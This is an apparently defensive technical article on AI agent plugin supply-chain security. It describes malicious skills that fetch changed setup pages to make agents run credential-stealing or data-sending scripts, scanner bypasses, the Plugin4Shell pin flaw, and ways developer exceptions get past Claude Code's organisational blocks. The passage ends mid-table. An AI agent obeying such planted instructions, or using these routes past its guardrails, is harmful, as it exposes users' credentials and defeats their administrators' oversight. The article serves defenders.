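Agents seem to follow malicious skills readily. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes a test by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 malicious skill files. The files succeeded about 96% of the time against Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% against Qwen Code. In Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code, by contrast, hostile text hidden in material the agent read hardly ever succeeded. The two tests used different models and attacks, which may explain much of the gap, but an agent also has more reason to obey a skill its user installed than a web page it reads.

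### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

On 6 August 2026, GitHub, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published a common plugin format called Agent Plugins 1.0. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that developers previously had to package plugins separately for each agent, even when the skill and server inside were identical. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting the format at launch.

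According to the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a folder containing a `plugin.json` file, which must give the plugin's name and the version of the specification it follows. The folder may contain skills, MCP servers or both, each in a fixed place.

The specification's main security rule requires an agent to refuse to read or run any plugin file whose real location is outside the plugin's folder. This stops a plugin from using a link to pass off a user's private key as one of its own documents. According to the specification, the rule does not restrict what a program can do once the agent has started it. Remote servers must use an encrypted connection, which protects the traffic but doesn't stop the server's owner from changing how the server behaves.

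The specification does not require a content hash, a signature or a pin. A plugin's version number is optional, and agents may use it to look for updates. A publisher could rewrite every instruction in a plugin without changing the version number and still conform to the specification.

One reasonable defence of this omission is that a hash stored inside a plugin would prove little, because anyone who altered the files could alter the hash too. The trusted copy has to be kept elsewhere, such as in the marketplace's catalogue or the user's own project. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* says the format deliberately leaves installation, distribution and policy to each agent. The drawback is that every vendor has to write its own check. Blake Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0* adds that a portable format lets one poisoned skill reach users of more products.

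The format can also separate a skill from the guardrail meant to accompany it. Version 1 doesn't cover hooks because they still differ too much between agents. An author can put hooks in a folder reserved for one agent, but agents that don't support that folder ignore it. If a plugin contained a skill for deploying a website and a hook that blocked deployments to the live server, another agent might load the skill without the hook.

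Similarly, if an MCP server fails to start, the agent must keep loading the rest of the plugin. This makes sense if the server runs a calendar tool, but the format gives plugin authors no way to declare that a skill shouldn't load unless its safety check also loads.

### A skill that changed without changing its files

On 22 June 2026 the security company AIR described a skill it had built to test marketplace reviews. The skill's stated purpose was to design a marketing page using Stitch, a Google tool. AIR submitted it to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it within days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

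The skill told agents to follow setup documentation at a web address AIR owned. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the registry skills.sh, passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page at that address with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

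The scanners had correctly found no malicious code in the files they were given. The mistake was to assume that those files contained all the instructions the agent would follow. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compared AIR's account with the public record on GitHub and found that, apart from the wrong address, the instructions would have been good practice in an honest skill. A reviewer could have caught the wrong address by looking up where Google hosts Stitch, but would have had to do the same for every link in every skill.

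Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed the same kinds of scanner with a different method. It pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until a scanner accepts it, the same advantage an attacker has against a public rule pack.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, which it counted by the email addresses the script sent back. If the figure is right, it is more informative than a download count because it includes only agents that ran the script. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed it, and AIR had a commercial interest in a striking result. The company was launching a managed marketplace, according to The Hacker News, and its other product is a firewall that evaluates skills and plugins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

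There is better evidence for the method than for the number. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills fetching outside pages are risky because the pages can change after vetting. Hoppe found that the skill was still in the marketplace repository in September, three months after AIR publicly explained what it was.

### Cloned skills and 1.7 million installs

In July an attacker used a similar delay to steal credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a lookalike name. The copies were clean when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program collecting passwords, cloud keys and other credentials.

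Users and their agents relied on a listing's name and popularity, and the listing had started to become popular while its files were still harmless. The altered instructions were in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone who read only the main skill file would have seen an ordinary task.

The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI, and defenders found those much faster.

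| Where the attacker published | Malicious from | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 11 July | About three weeks |
| PyPI, first package | 13 July | Under two hours |
| PyPI, second package | 20 July | Under an hour |

PyPI's outside researchers are used to looking for this kind of code. The skills were harder to recognise because they contained instructions to fetch the malicious program rather than the program itself. They were on the registry's public list of trending skills for much of July. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August while gathering examples for a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

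By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. Zenity stresses that this is not the number of users, which might be much smaller, judging by its other figures. On 11 July, six of the skills showed a total of 46,600 installs. The leading one showed 7,800, about a sixth of the total, so the other five must each have had nearly as many. Several of the skills later showed about 300,000 installs each.

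The most likely explanation is that most installations added the entire family at once. The 1.7 million skill installs would then represent roughly 300,000 installations, some of them repeats by the same person or automated system. Some also happened before 11 July, while the skills were still clean.

Not every installation of an altered skill led to a theft, since the agent had to reach the setup instructions and follow them. Zenity saw the malicious program running in its own tests but doesn't know how many people lost credentials. It advises users to treat a computer as compromised if the program ran, and to replace its credentials if they can't rule that out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove it from users' machines, so users have to delete their own copies.

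### A pin that four agents did not check

Marketplaces can protect users from later changes by pinning a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact snapshot of the code. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed a gap in this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that the code it received matched. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

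Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless installed plugin even if the user made no mistake. The attacker did need control of the repository, for example through a stolen account or a project that had changed hands. AIR says that repository takeovers had already affected 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents, which is again the company's own figure.

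The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw. AIR demonstrated the attack with its own test exploits, so the figure is not a count of victims. AIR says a marketplace could have blocked the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub doesn't allow the arrangement the attack required. Plugins on GitHub were therefore at risk mainly in Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw.

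AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Response by 27 September |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

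OpenAI's public changelog mentions the new check. None of the nine items in Anthropic's release notes did, so users who read them had no reason to update quickly. Silence was defensible in June, when an announcement would have alerted attackers to the same flaw in three other products. It was harder to justify after AIR's disclosure, but Digital Matters still found no security advisory from any of the four vendors. GitHub's documentation, meanwhile, described pinned installations as immune to this kind of change.

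Four companies wrote their own installers and all left out the same step, so switching from one of these agents to another would not have avoided the flaw. Different coding agents similarly made the same mistake about circles in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

### Making sure the reviewed files are the ones that run

A review doesn't cover files changed afterwards, so an agent needs to check that the files it is about to run are the ones the reviewer approved. For Plugin4Shell, the missing check takes one line of code, according to Constantin (2026) in *Plugin4Shell*. After downloading the plugin, the agent compares it with the pin and stops if they differ. This barely inconveniences users, who notice the check only when something is wrong. The agent has to do this because a marketplace cannot see which files arrive on the user's computer.

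Someone could still change the files after installation. Zeph, another agent, records a hash of each plugin's contents when the user installs it and checks the hash again whenever it loads the plugin. If a user edits an installed skill to suit a project, the skill would presumably fail this check too. Zeph also lets plugins tighten the user's security settings but not loosen them, so a malicious plugin can't add a command to the list of allowed ones.

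Teams that use several agents need a record they can all read. samy-blog proposes Seal, a file of plugin hashes that a team keeps with its code. If a plugin changes, the agent does not load it until someone accepts the new version. This would catch changes made through a stolen publisher account, as well as legitimate updates that alter how the agent behaves. Seal cannot show whether the first version was safe, so a team that pinned the Paperclip clones after 11 July would have kept the malicious instructions.

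The main drawback is the time reviews take. In a hypothetical team with 20 plugins that each change twice a month, someone would have to approve 480 updates a year. At ten minutes each, that is 80 hours. People might start approving updates without reading them, as they do with permission prompts. A matching hash would then show only that the files were the same as a version nobody had examined. A team can reduce the work by installing fewer plugins. It can also have one person review each update for everyone, but one careless approval would then affect the whole team.

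Users can install Apache Magpie quickly from a marketplace or adopt it fully. Full adoption includes a pin stored in the project and a check for files that no longer match it. Magpie treats its signed source release as the official version and the marketplace entry as a convenience.

In November GitHub gave companies a way to centralise the decision. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that administrators can require all Copilot skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins. This makes it easier to know what is running, but developers have to package their skills as plugins before Copilot will use them. The setting also doesn't add the missing check on pinned versions.

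### Instructions that arrive later

None of these checks would have stopped AIR's skill, because its files stayed the same. An MCP server can create the same problem. The Agent Plugins format lets a plugin name a remote server by its web address, and the server's owner can change what the server does without changing the plugin. A local server may download other programs when it starts, as the pinned copies of trivy-action did.

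The strictest fix is to put everything the skill needs inside the reviewed folder and block the skill's network access. This works for a skill that formats documents but not for one that deploys a website. Copied documentation also goes out of date, which is why an honest author might link to the live version. A less restrictive option is to allow connections only to listed addresses, but somebody has to maintain the list, and a permitted page can still change.

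Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills. This avoids relying on an unknown publisher but loses the expertise that makes shared skills useful. A home-made skill can still link to a page that someone else controls.

A guardrail that checks an agent's actions can help regardless of how the instructions reached the agent. AIR's rewritten page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script. DefenseClaw's default rules check for this kind of command, and Claude Code's classifier would normally review it. Either guardrail might miss a particular command, but both can still catch one when the page has changed since its review.

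Changed advice is harder to catch when it leads to ordinary actions. A rewritten page could lead the agent to choose a weaker encryption setting in a file it was already going to edit. Claude Code's classifier doesn't review most project edits, so a person would have to notice the setting when reading the code.

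## How local changes combine with shared defaults

Most users of a shared rule set eventually want to change it, for example to protect their own database or allow a command that it blocks. The effect of a change depends on how the software builds the final list of rules and which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Mistakes in either can remove protection without an error message. In Claude Code, leaving out one short marker discards a whole list of built-in rules, and a developer's exception can cancel a block that an organisation meant everyone to keep.

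### Replacing, copying or inheriting a list

Suppose a rule pack blocks force pushes, production deploys, and install scripts that an agent downloads and runs in one step. A team using the pack adds its own rule to stop agents from changing the structure of its database. Later, the pack's maintainers add a fourth rule to the pack, which blocks requests for the host machine's credentials.

| How the software treats the team's list | Rules after the team's edit | Rules after the upstream's update |
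|---|---|---|
| Replaces the pack with it | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces the pack, but the team copied the pack's rules into it first | 4 | 4 |
| Adds it to the pack | 4 | 5 |

The copied list and the inherited list contain the same four rules on the first day, so no test run then could tell them apart. The team would learn that its list was a copy only when an upstream fix failed to arrive.

Copying the default rules protects a team when the provider later loosens one. A team that copied Claude Code's rules in March 2026 would have kept the block on pushing to the main branch, which Anthropic later relaxed. But the team would also have had to read every later change and decide whether to copy it.

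A team that wants more protection only needs to add rules. If it wants to permit something the pack blocks, it needs an exception, and the software must then determine whether the exception or the block takes precedence.

### Which rule wins

XACML, an access-control standard from the industry standards body OASIS, precisely defines the possible answers to an access request. OASIS's February 2026 draft, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, reworks the standard's core model so that it no longer depends on one file format.

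In XACML, each rule returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if it doesn't match the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents a decision. A combining algorithm turns these results into one:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does, so deny wins.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does, so allow wins.
- First-applicable goes through the rules in order and returns the result of the first one that matches.
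- Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and otherwise Deny.
- Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does, and otherwise Permit.

Suppose the team adds an exception that permits force pushes to branches whose names start with `scratch/`. If an agent proposes a force push to `scratch/test`, both the pack's block and the team's exception match. The table also covers a command that no rule matches, and a force push to the main branch while the pack's block is broken.

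| Algorithm | Force push to a scratch branch | Command that no rule matches | Force push to main, block broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable, pack listed first | Deny | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable, exception listed first | Permit | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
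| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

When the result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the program that asked for the decision has to choose what to do. Permit-unless-deny is as strict as deny-overrides on the scratch branch, but it allows the push to main when the rule that blocks it is broken. DefenseClaw does much the same when a pattern is invalid. Deny-unless-permit is safer when a rule breaks, but someone has to list every permitted action in advance, which is hard when an agent runs hundreds of different commands.

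None of these algorithms gives priority to the narrower rule, although people often expect a specific exception to override a general block. If deny rules take precedence, the team can't use scratch branches as it wants and may ask for the whole block to be removed. If allow rules take precedence, the narrow exception works, but so would a careless one that permitted every Git command.

XACML has one more option for whole policies, called only-one-applicable. If two policies apply to a request, it returns Indeterminate instead of choosing between them. That would suit two packs meant to cover separate subjects, since any overlap would be a mistake that someone should look at. It would not work for exceptions, because every exception overlaps with a block.

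### What Claude Code drops without "$defaults"

Auto mode has four lists of prose rules that users can change. The `environment` list describes what to trust and what to treat as sensitive. The `soft_deny` list contains blocks that an exception in the `allow` list or an explicit request can lift. The `hard_deny` list contains blocks that neither can lift.

When auto mode launched, a custom list of rules replaced Anthropic's built-in list. On launch day, Claude Code Digest (2026) called this "a dangerous configuration trap" and advised organisations to print the built-in rules and merge their own into them. Following that advice produces the copied list from the example. A month later, Claude Code Digest reported a better option. According to the *Claude Code Changelog*, users could now put `"$defaults"` in a list to keep the built-in rules alongside their own. Claude Code inserts Anthropic's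 current rules there, so users also get later changes to them.

A list without the marker still replaces the built-in one. Auto mode's built-in soft blocks include force pushes, piped install scripts and production deploys, so the example is close to a real case. A team that writes one soft block and omits the marker loses every built-in soft block, including those three. Omitting the marker from `hard_deny` removes the built-in rule against sending private data out. Anthropic evaluates each list separately, so a mistake in one leaves the other three intact.

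Anthropic's list of blocks appears to have roughly doubled since launch, so teams that copied it then and never updated their copy could be missing around half of the current blocks.

Users can check for both mistakes without running anything dangerous. `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the built-in rules, and `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in effect. Comparing the two outputs shows which built-in rules are missing. `claude auto-mode critique` uses a model to look for ambiguous or redundant custom rules.

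Anthropic's own setup command, `/auto-mode-setup`, creates a partial copy of the defaults. It scans a project and drafts entries that the user can accept or discard as a whole. It writes the `environment` list without `"$defaults"` because the draft already lists the built-in entries it left unchanged. When it adds entries to the other three lists, it normally includes `"$defaults"`, but it omits the marker from an `allow` list that the user had already written without it.

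After setup, users therefore keep receiving new block rules, but not new or improved descriptions of the environment. For example, an entry about how isolated the host machine is requires version 2.1.257, which also introduced the block on requesting the host's credentials. Someone who ran the setup command on version 2.1.240 and later upgraded would receive the block but not the entry. The block may still work as intended, since the classifier is cautious about hosts that haven't been described to it, but Anthropic presumably wrote the two to work together.

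The copied list also includes Anthropic's rough tests for what is sensitive, such as treating any host with "prod" in its name as a production machine. If Anthropic improves that test, the user's copy will still have the old one.

The reason for this design is probably that many built-in entries read "None configured", which would contradict the user's list of trusted servers and might confuse a classifier given both. Adding the marker by hand would restore the updates but also the contradictions. It is probably better to rerun the setup command after a major update and choose to replace the old list.

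### When a developer's exception defeats an organisation's rule

An organisation can deploy managed settings to every developer's machine. Anthropic ranks these above command-line options, which rank above a developer's local settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the developer's general settings. If a setting takes a single value, the value from the highest-ranked source applies. Lists of permission rules and the four auto mode lists are merged across sources, so the higher rank of managed settings doesn't by itself stop a developer from adding an exception.

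Suppose the organisation blocks force pushes and a developer wants to make one. The organisation could put its rule in any of three places, and the developer might get past it in three ways.

| Where the organisation puts the block | Auto mode exception | Explicit request to the agent | Narrow permission rule that allows the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `soft_deny` | Works | Works | Works |
| `hard_deny` | Fails | Fails | Works by default |
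| Managed permission deny rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |

As the first row shows, a developer can override the organisation's soft block with an exception in their own `allow` list, which may surprise an administrator. The developer cannot delete the soft block, but `allow` takes precedence over it. Anthropic describes the combination as "additive, not a hard policy boundary".

The order of the checks explains the last column. A narrow permission rule can approve a command before it reaches the classifier, and only the classifier enforces `hard_deny`. An organisation can close this gap by sending every shell command to the classifier, or by making Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the managed ones.

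So of the three, only the managed deny rule holds by default, but like any pattern rule, it misses the same action written another way. A hard block covers the action however it is written, if the classifier recognises it. An organisation should use both for actions that must never happen.

If administrators restrict permission rules to the managed ones, Claude Code also ignores developers' stricter rules. A developer who had blocked access to a folder of private notes, for example, would lose that block. Anthropic's *Managed settings* therefore advises administrators to move any deny and ask rules they rely on into the managed settings.

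When permission rules from different files conflict, a deny overrides an allow, whether the deny comes from the developer or the project. Anthropic does permit one kind of exception to a file rule. A settings file can block every file whose name ends in `.env` and then exempt `sample.env`, as long as the exemption comes after the block. The exemption affects only rules from the same file, so a developer cannot use one to cancel an organisation's block. This is a sensible compromise, because only whoever wrote a block can make narrow exceptions to it.

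Until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.74, a bug in Claude Code let a user's allow rules bypass an organisation's ask rules, contrary to the documented order of precedence. An administrator who had read the documentation but never tried a matching command would have had no reason to suspect the bug.

A mod, which is an add-on that can answer permission checks, can approve a call that the user's own deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. On other machines the deny rule stands unless the organisation chooses otherwise. Anthropic has also changed mods' own tool calls so that they no longer trigger the user's ask rules. A person who installs a mod is therefore trusting its author with some permission decisions, as well as with the mod's stated purpose.

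### What a repository may change

A code repository can contain settings for everyone who works on it, including people who downloaded it from a stranger. Claude Code generally lets those settings tighten protection but not loosen it. The repository's deny and ask rules apply at once, while its allow rules take effect only after the user has seen them and accepted the folder as trusted. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, a repository can stop the agent's file tools from reading outside the project when working in that repository, but it can't lift such a block if the user has set it.

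Claude Code ignores auto mode settings in a repository, even those that only add blocks. This prevents a downloaded project, or a build step that edits its files, from adding its own exceptions. It also means a team can't share its extra soft blocks by committing them with the code. The team has to use managed settings instead, which Claude Code fetches at startup and then every hour, according to Anthropic.

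The classifier reads the repository's CLAUDE.md file, so an instruction there such as "never force push" affects both the agent and the classifier. Teams can use the file to share a restriction. An attacker may also be able to use it to present a dangerous action as normal for the project, so users should read the file before they trust the folder.

### When an organisation has two policies

One of an organisation's own policies can also replace another. Suppose the security team gives every machine a policy file with a deny rule against force pushes. Later, the IT department uses Anthropic's admin console to set a default model for everyone. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked managed source that contains any policy setting and ignores most settings in the others. The console outranks the file, so the deny rule stops applying.

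Claude Code doesn't warn anyone when it skips a source, although its `/status` command lists the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to merge the sources instead. Merging applies the allow rules from both sources as well as the deny rules, so Anthropic recommends it only when administrators control every source below the highest one.

Claude Code has stronger safeguards for damaged managed lists. If it can't read the deny list or the ask list, it also withholds the allow list, so permissions don't apply without their intended restrictions. If only one permission rule is invalid, it skips that rule with a warning and keeps the rest. Auto mode is stricter. If it drops even one invalid entry from either list of blocks, it withholds the exceptions and the trusted environment. Both safeguards date from version 2.1.282.

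In the sandbox, the more specific rule takes precedence. An organisation can stop sandboxed commands from reading a developer's home directory, but the developer can reopen a folder inside it unless the organisation has locked the list of allowed folders. A block on a specific file still applies when the folder containing it is reopened. In Claude Code's permission rules, deny always takes precedence, so someone who expects the same elsewhere would be wrong about both the sandbox and auto mode's soft blocks.

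### Exceptions in firewalls, ad blockers and code scanners

Most network firewalls check their rules from top to bottom and apply the first match, though some apply the last. In a first-match firewall, an early rule can make a later one useless, which specialists call shadowing. If the team in the example used a first-match guardrail and put "allow every Git command" at the top, it would still see five blocks on the list, but the one on force pushes would never take effect. Any later upstream improvement to that block would also have no effect.

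Shadowing also occurs when deny rules take precedence, but it is less dangerous there. A broad deny rule makes a narrow allow rule useless, and the user soon notices because the agent can't do its work. Nobody gets a similar signal when a broad allow rule disables a block.

In most ad blockers, an exception overrides an ordinary block regardless of their order. The ad blocker merges all of the user's lists, so an exception in one can cancel a block in another. Acceptable Ads depends on this, since its exceptions come in a separate list from EasyList's blocks. But installing a second list for extra protection can also reduce the protection from the first. uBlock Origin lets list authors mark a block as important so that ordinary exceptions don't affect it, which makes it similar to auto mode's `hard_deny`.

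Users of OWASP's Core Rule Set can write exclusions, which switch off a rule by its number, either across the whole site or for only one field on one page. They keep exclusions in separate files, so upgrading the rules doesn't erase them. But an excluded rule also stays off after the project fixes it. A site that had excluded the faulty encoding rule because of false alarms would still not run it after installing the January 2026 fix. Excluding a whole category is riskier, because it also switches off rules that the project adds to the category later.

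With Semgrep, a programmer can silence a finding by writing a `nosemgrep` comment beside the code. The comment silences every rule on that line, including any added later, unless it names a specific rule to silence.

The comment can also stay in the code after the reason for it is gone. In the invoice program, a programmer might reasonably silence the path-traversal warning while the file name comes from a fixed list. If a colleague later changed the code to take the name from the web request, the comment would hide a real flaw. A coding agent can also add such comments to its own code, so a team that uses Semgrep to check its agents should review new suppressions or run the scanner with the option that ignores suppression comments.

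CodeQL uses a plus sign much as Claude Code uses `"$defaults"`. A project can list extra queries both in a configuration file and in the workflow that starts the scan. The workflow's list replaces the file's list unless it begins with a plus sign, in which case CodeQL runs both. Forgetting the plus sign is less serious than forgetting `"$defaults"`, because the standard queries still run unless the project has disabled them.

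This table compares the systems on the points that matter most to someone making a local change.

| System | Can a local edit silently remove shared protection? | Do later fixes still take effect? | Who can loosen a shared rule? | Can the user see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rules | Rarely, because deny wins | Yes, if the organisation delivers them centrally | Whoever controls the file that contains the rule | Yes, with the file each rule came from |
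| Claude Code auto mode | Yes, by omitting `"$defaults"` | Only in lists with the marker | Any developer, for soft blocks | Yes, with one command |
| First-match firewall | Yes, by shadowing | Not if an earlier rule shadows them | Anyone who can put a rule higher up | The rules, but not easily their combined effect |
| Ad blocker | Yes, through an exception in any list | Yes, unless an exception cancels them | The user and the author of every installed list | Partly, in blockers that log their decisions |
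| Core Rule Set | Yes, through a broad exclusion | Yes, except in excluded rules | The site's operator | Yes, by reading the exclusions |
| Semgrep | Yes, one line at a time | Yes, except on lines with a general suppression | Anyone who can edit the code | Yes, in the code itself |
| CodeQL | Yes, by omitting the plus sign | Yes, for the standard queries | Anyone who can edit the workflow | Yes, in the record of the scan |

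For most teams, how much a mistake can affect probably matters more than how many people could make it. Each Semgrep suppression affects a single line and appears in the code that reviewers read, which limits the risk of letting so many people write them. Auto mode's lists are easier to inspect as a whole, but one omission can remove dozens of rules from every project the developer works on.

Auto mode and CodeQL also share an avoidable weakness, in that the shortest way to write a local list discards other people's rules. Changing this now would change what existing files do, including those meant to replace the shared list entirely. A new rule pack has no existing files to break, so it can add local rules to the shared list by default and require an explicit marker to replace it.

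## When to install rule updates: faulty, poisoned and stale releases

Users of a shared rule list automatically receive the upstream's mistakes along with its fixes. They can avoid many of these mistakes by waiting to install an update, but this also leaves open any gap that the update closes. A wait of one to three days is usually worth it for routine updates, but even a day is probably too long if attackers are already using the gap.

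### Three outages without an attacker

At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to the company's firewall rules. The change used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's whole network. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that the network lost about 80% of its traffic and that the outage lasted 27 minutes.

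The cause was one text pattern, part of which matched any text, then any text again, then an equals sign. When one way of dividing the text among these parts fails, the matching program goes back and tries another, so the number of steps grows much faster than the length of the text. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to process three characters and 555 steps to process 22.

Cloudflare had released the rule in a mode that only logs matches, but the firewall still had to run it. The rule had passed the company's tests, which checked what the firewall blocked and let through across a huge collection of requests but didn't measure processor use. A few weeks earlier, Cloudflare had also mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns.

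Cloudflare released new versions of its software first to its own employees and then to growing groups of customers. Rules skipped these stages and reached every server within seconds, so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. But this rule wasn't urgent. Cloudflare had made 476 rule changes in 60 days, and its procedure let routine ones skip the stages too.

Engineers had trouble reaching their control panel, which depended on the failing network. They switched the firewall off worldwide from 14:07 to 14:52, so customers went without it for 45 minutes. Cloudflare then inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns and decided to roll out rule changes in stages, except during active attacks.

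CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software detects attacks on companies' computers, had a worse failure on 19 July 2024. A new file of detection rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules could refer to 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was written as if Falcon supplied all 21.

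CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The damage lasted longer than those 78 minutes because withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be back online.

Some customers had set the Falcon software to stay one or two versions behind, but that setting didn't cover detection rules, so they couldn't use it to delay the file. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. Users who pin a guardrail program should check whether it downloads its rules separately.

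Cloudflare had another firewall-related outage on 5 December 2025. It was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it released this change gradually. But an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

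Cloudflare was already reviewing that system after an outage on 18 November, but hadn't finished making it safer. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) described a company-wide plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) says that the gradual move to inspecting larger requests caused a surge in false alarms, so the company reversed it for paying customers.

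None of the changes that caused these outages was meant to block anything. The 2019 rule only logged matches, CrowdStrike's file gathered data on possible new attacks, and the 2025 change turned off a test tool. A maintainer who used gradual rollouts only for new blocking rules would have sent all three changes to everyone at once.

### When a wait is worth its cost

Suppose a poisoned release is available for two hours. A system that updates once a day at a random time has a 2/24, or 8.3%, chance of installing it. A system that updates every hour is certain to install it. A three-day wait protects both if someone withdraws the release within that time, but it also delays every fix by three days.

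The balance depends on seven quantities:

- *B* is the number of bad releases a year that someone withdraws before the wait ends.
- *c* is the chance that a system without a wait installs one of them.
- *H* is the harm from installing one.
- *G* is the number of gaps a year that updates close.
- *d* is the length of the wait in days.
- *h* is the chance per day that an open gap lets a harmful action through on this system.
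- *L* is the harm from one such action.

Waiting does less harm than updating at once when

*B* · *c* · *H* > *G* · *d* · *h* · *L*.

In an invented example, a pack has one poisoned release every five years (*B* = 0.2), which is available for two hours. The user either updates daily (*c* = 0.083) or waits three days. The pack closes 12 gaps a year, and a poisoned release does as much harm as a missed action. The two choices carry equal expected harm when *h*, the daily chance of harm from each gap, is 0.2 × 0.083 / (12 × 3), or about 1 in 2,160. Waiting is better if *h* is lower. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

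| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,160 |
| The wait is one day | 1 in 720 |
| The wait is seven days | 1 in 5,040 |
| The system updates every hour | 1 in 180 |
| A poisoned release does ten times the harm | 1 in 216 |
| The pack closes 52 gaps a year | 1 in 9,360 |
| Urgent fixes skip the wait, so only two gaps a year stay open longer | 1 in 360 |

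If an agent would run into a particular gap by accident about once in ten years, *h* is about 1 in 3,650. In the basic example, a three-day wait is then better, but a seven-day wait is not.

The result changes when there is an attacker, because publishing a fix also reveals the gap. One reader of Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) pointed out that language models make it quick to work out from a fix how to attack systems that lack it. Another replied that attackers may be able to try only 1% of sites a day, which leaves most users time to update. At that rate, a three-day wait still adds a 3% chance of harm for a single gap, while in the basic example it prevents only a 1.7% chance a year of installing a poisoned release. One such gap a year is therefore enough to make waiting on every update a bad choice.

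The waiting period also adds to existing delays. *YUL* (2026) notes that a project keeps running an old version until somebody merges the update, and a waiting period postpones the merge. A team that takes a week to approve updates may already have most of the protection that a waiting period offers.

### How quickly people find malicious releases

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks, including the ones on LiteLLM and Ultralytics, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because none is known to have stayed online longer than 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

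These were well-documented attacks on existing packages, and others may take longer to find. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Security advisories appeared within a day for 76% of them, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Waiting to install probably protects users somewhat better than these figures suggest, because npm often removes a release before the advisory appears. But neither set includes malicious releases that nobody has found.

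Many tools now delay updates by default. The VS Code and Debian entries in this table come from Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), and the pnpm entry comes from Santos-Grueiro. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains the default delay in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates.

| Tool | Default wait | What can arrive sooner |
|---|---|---|
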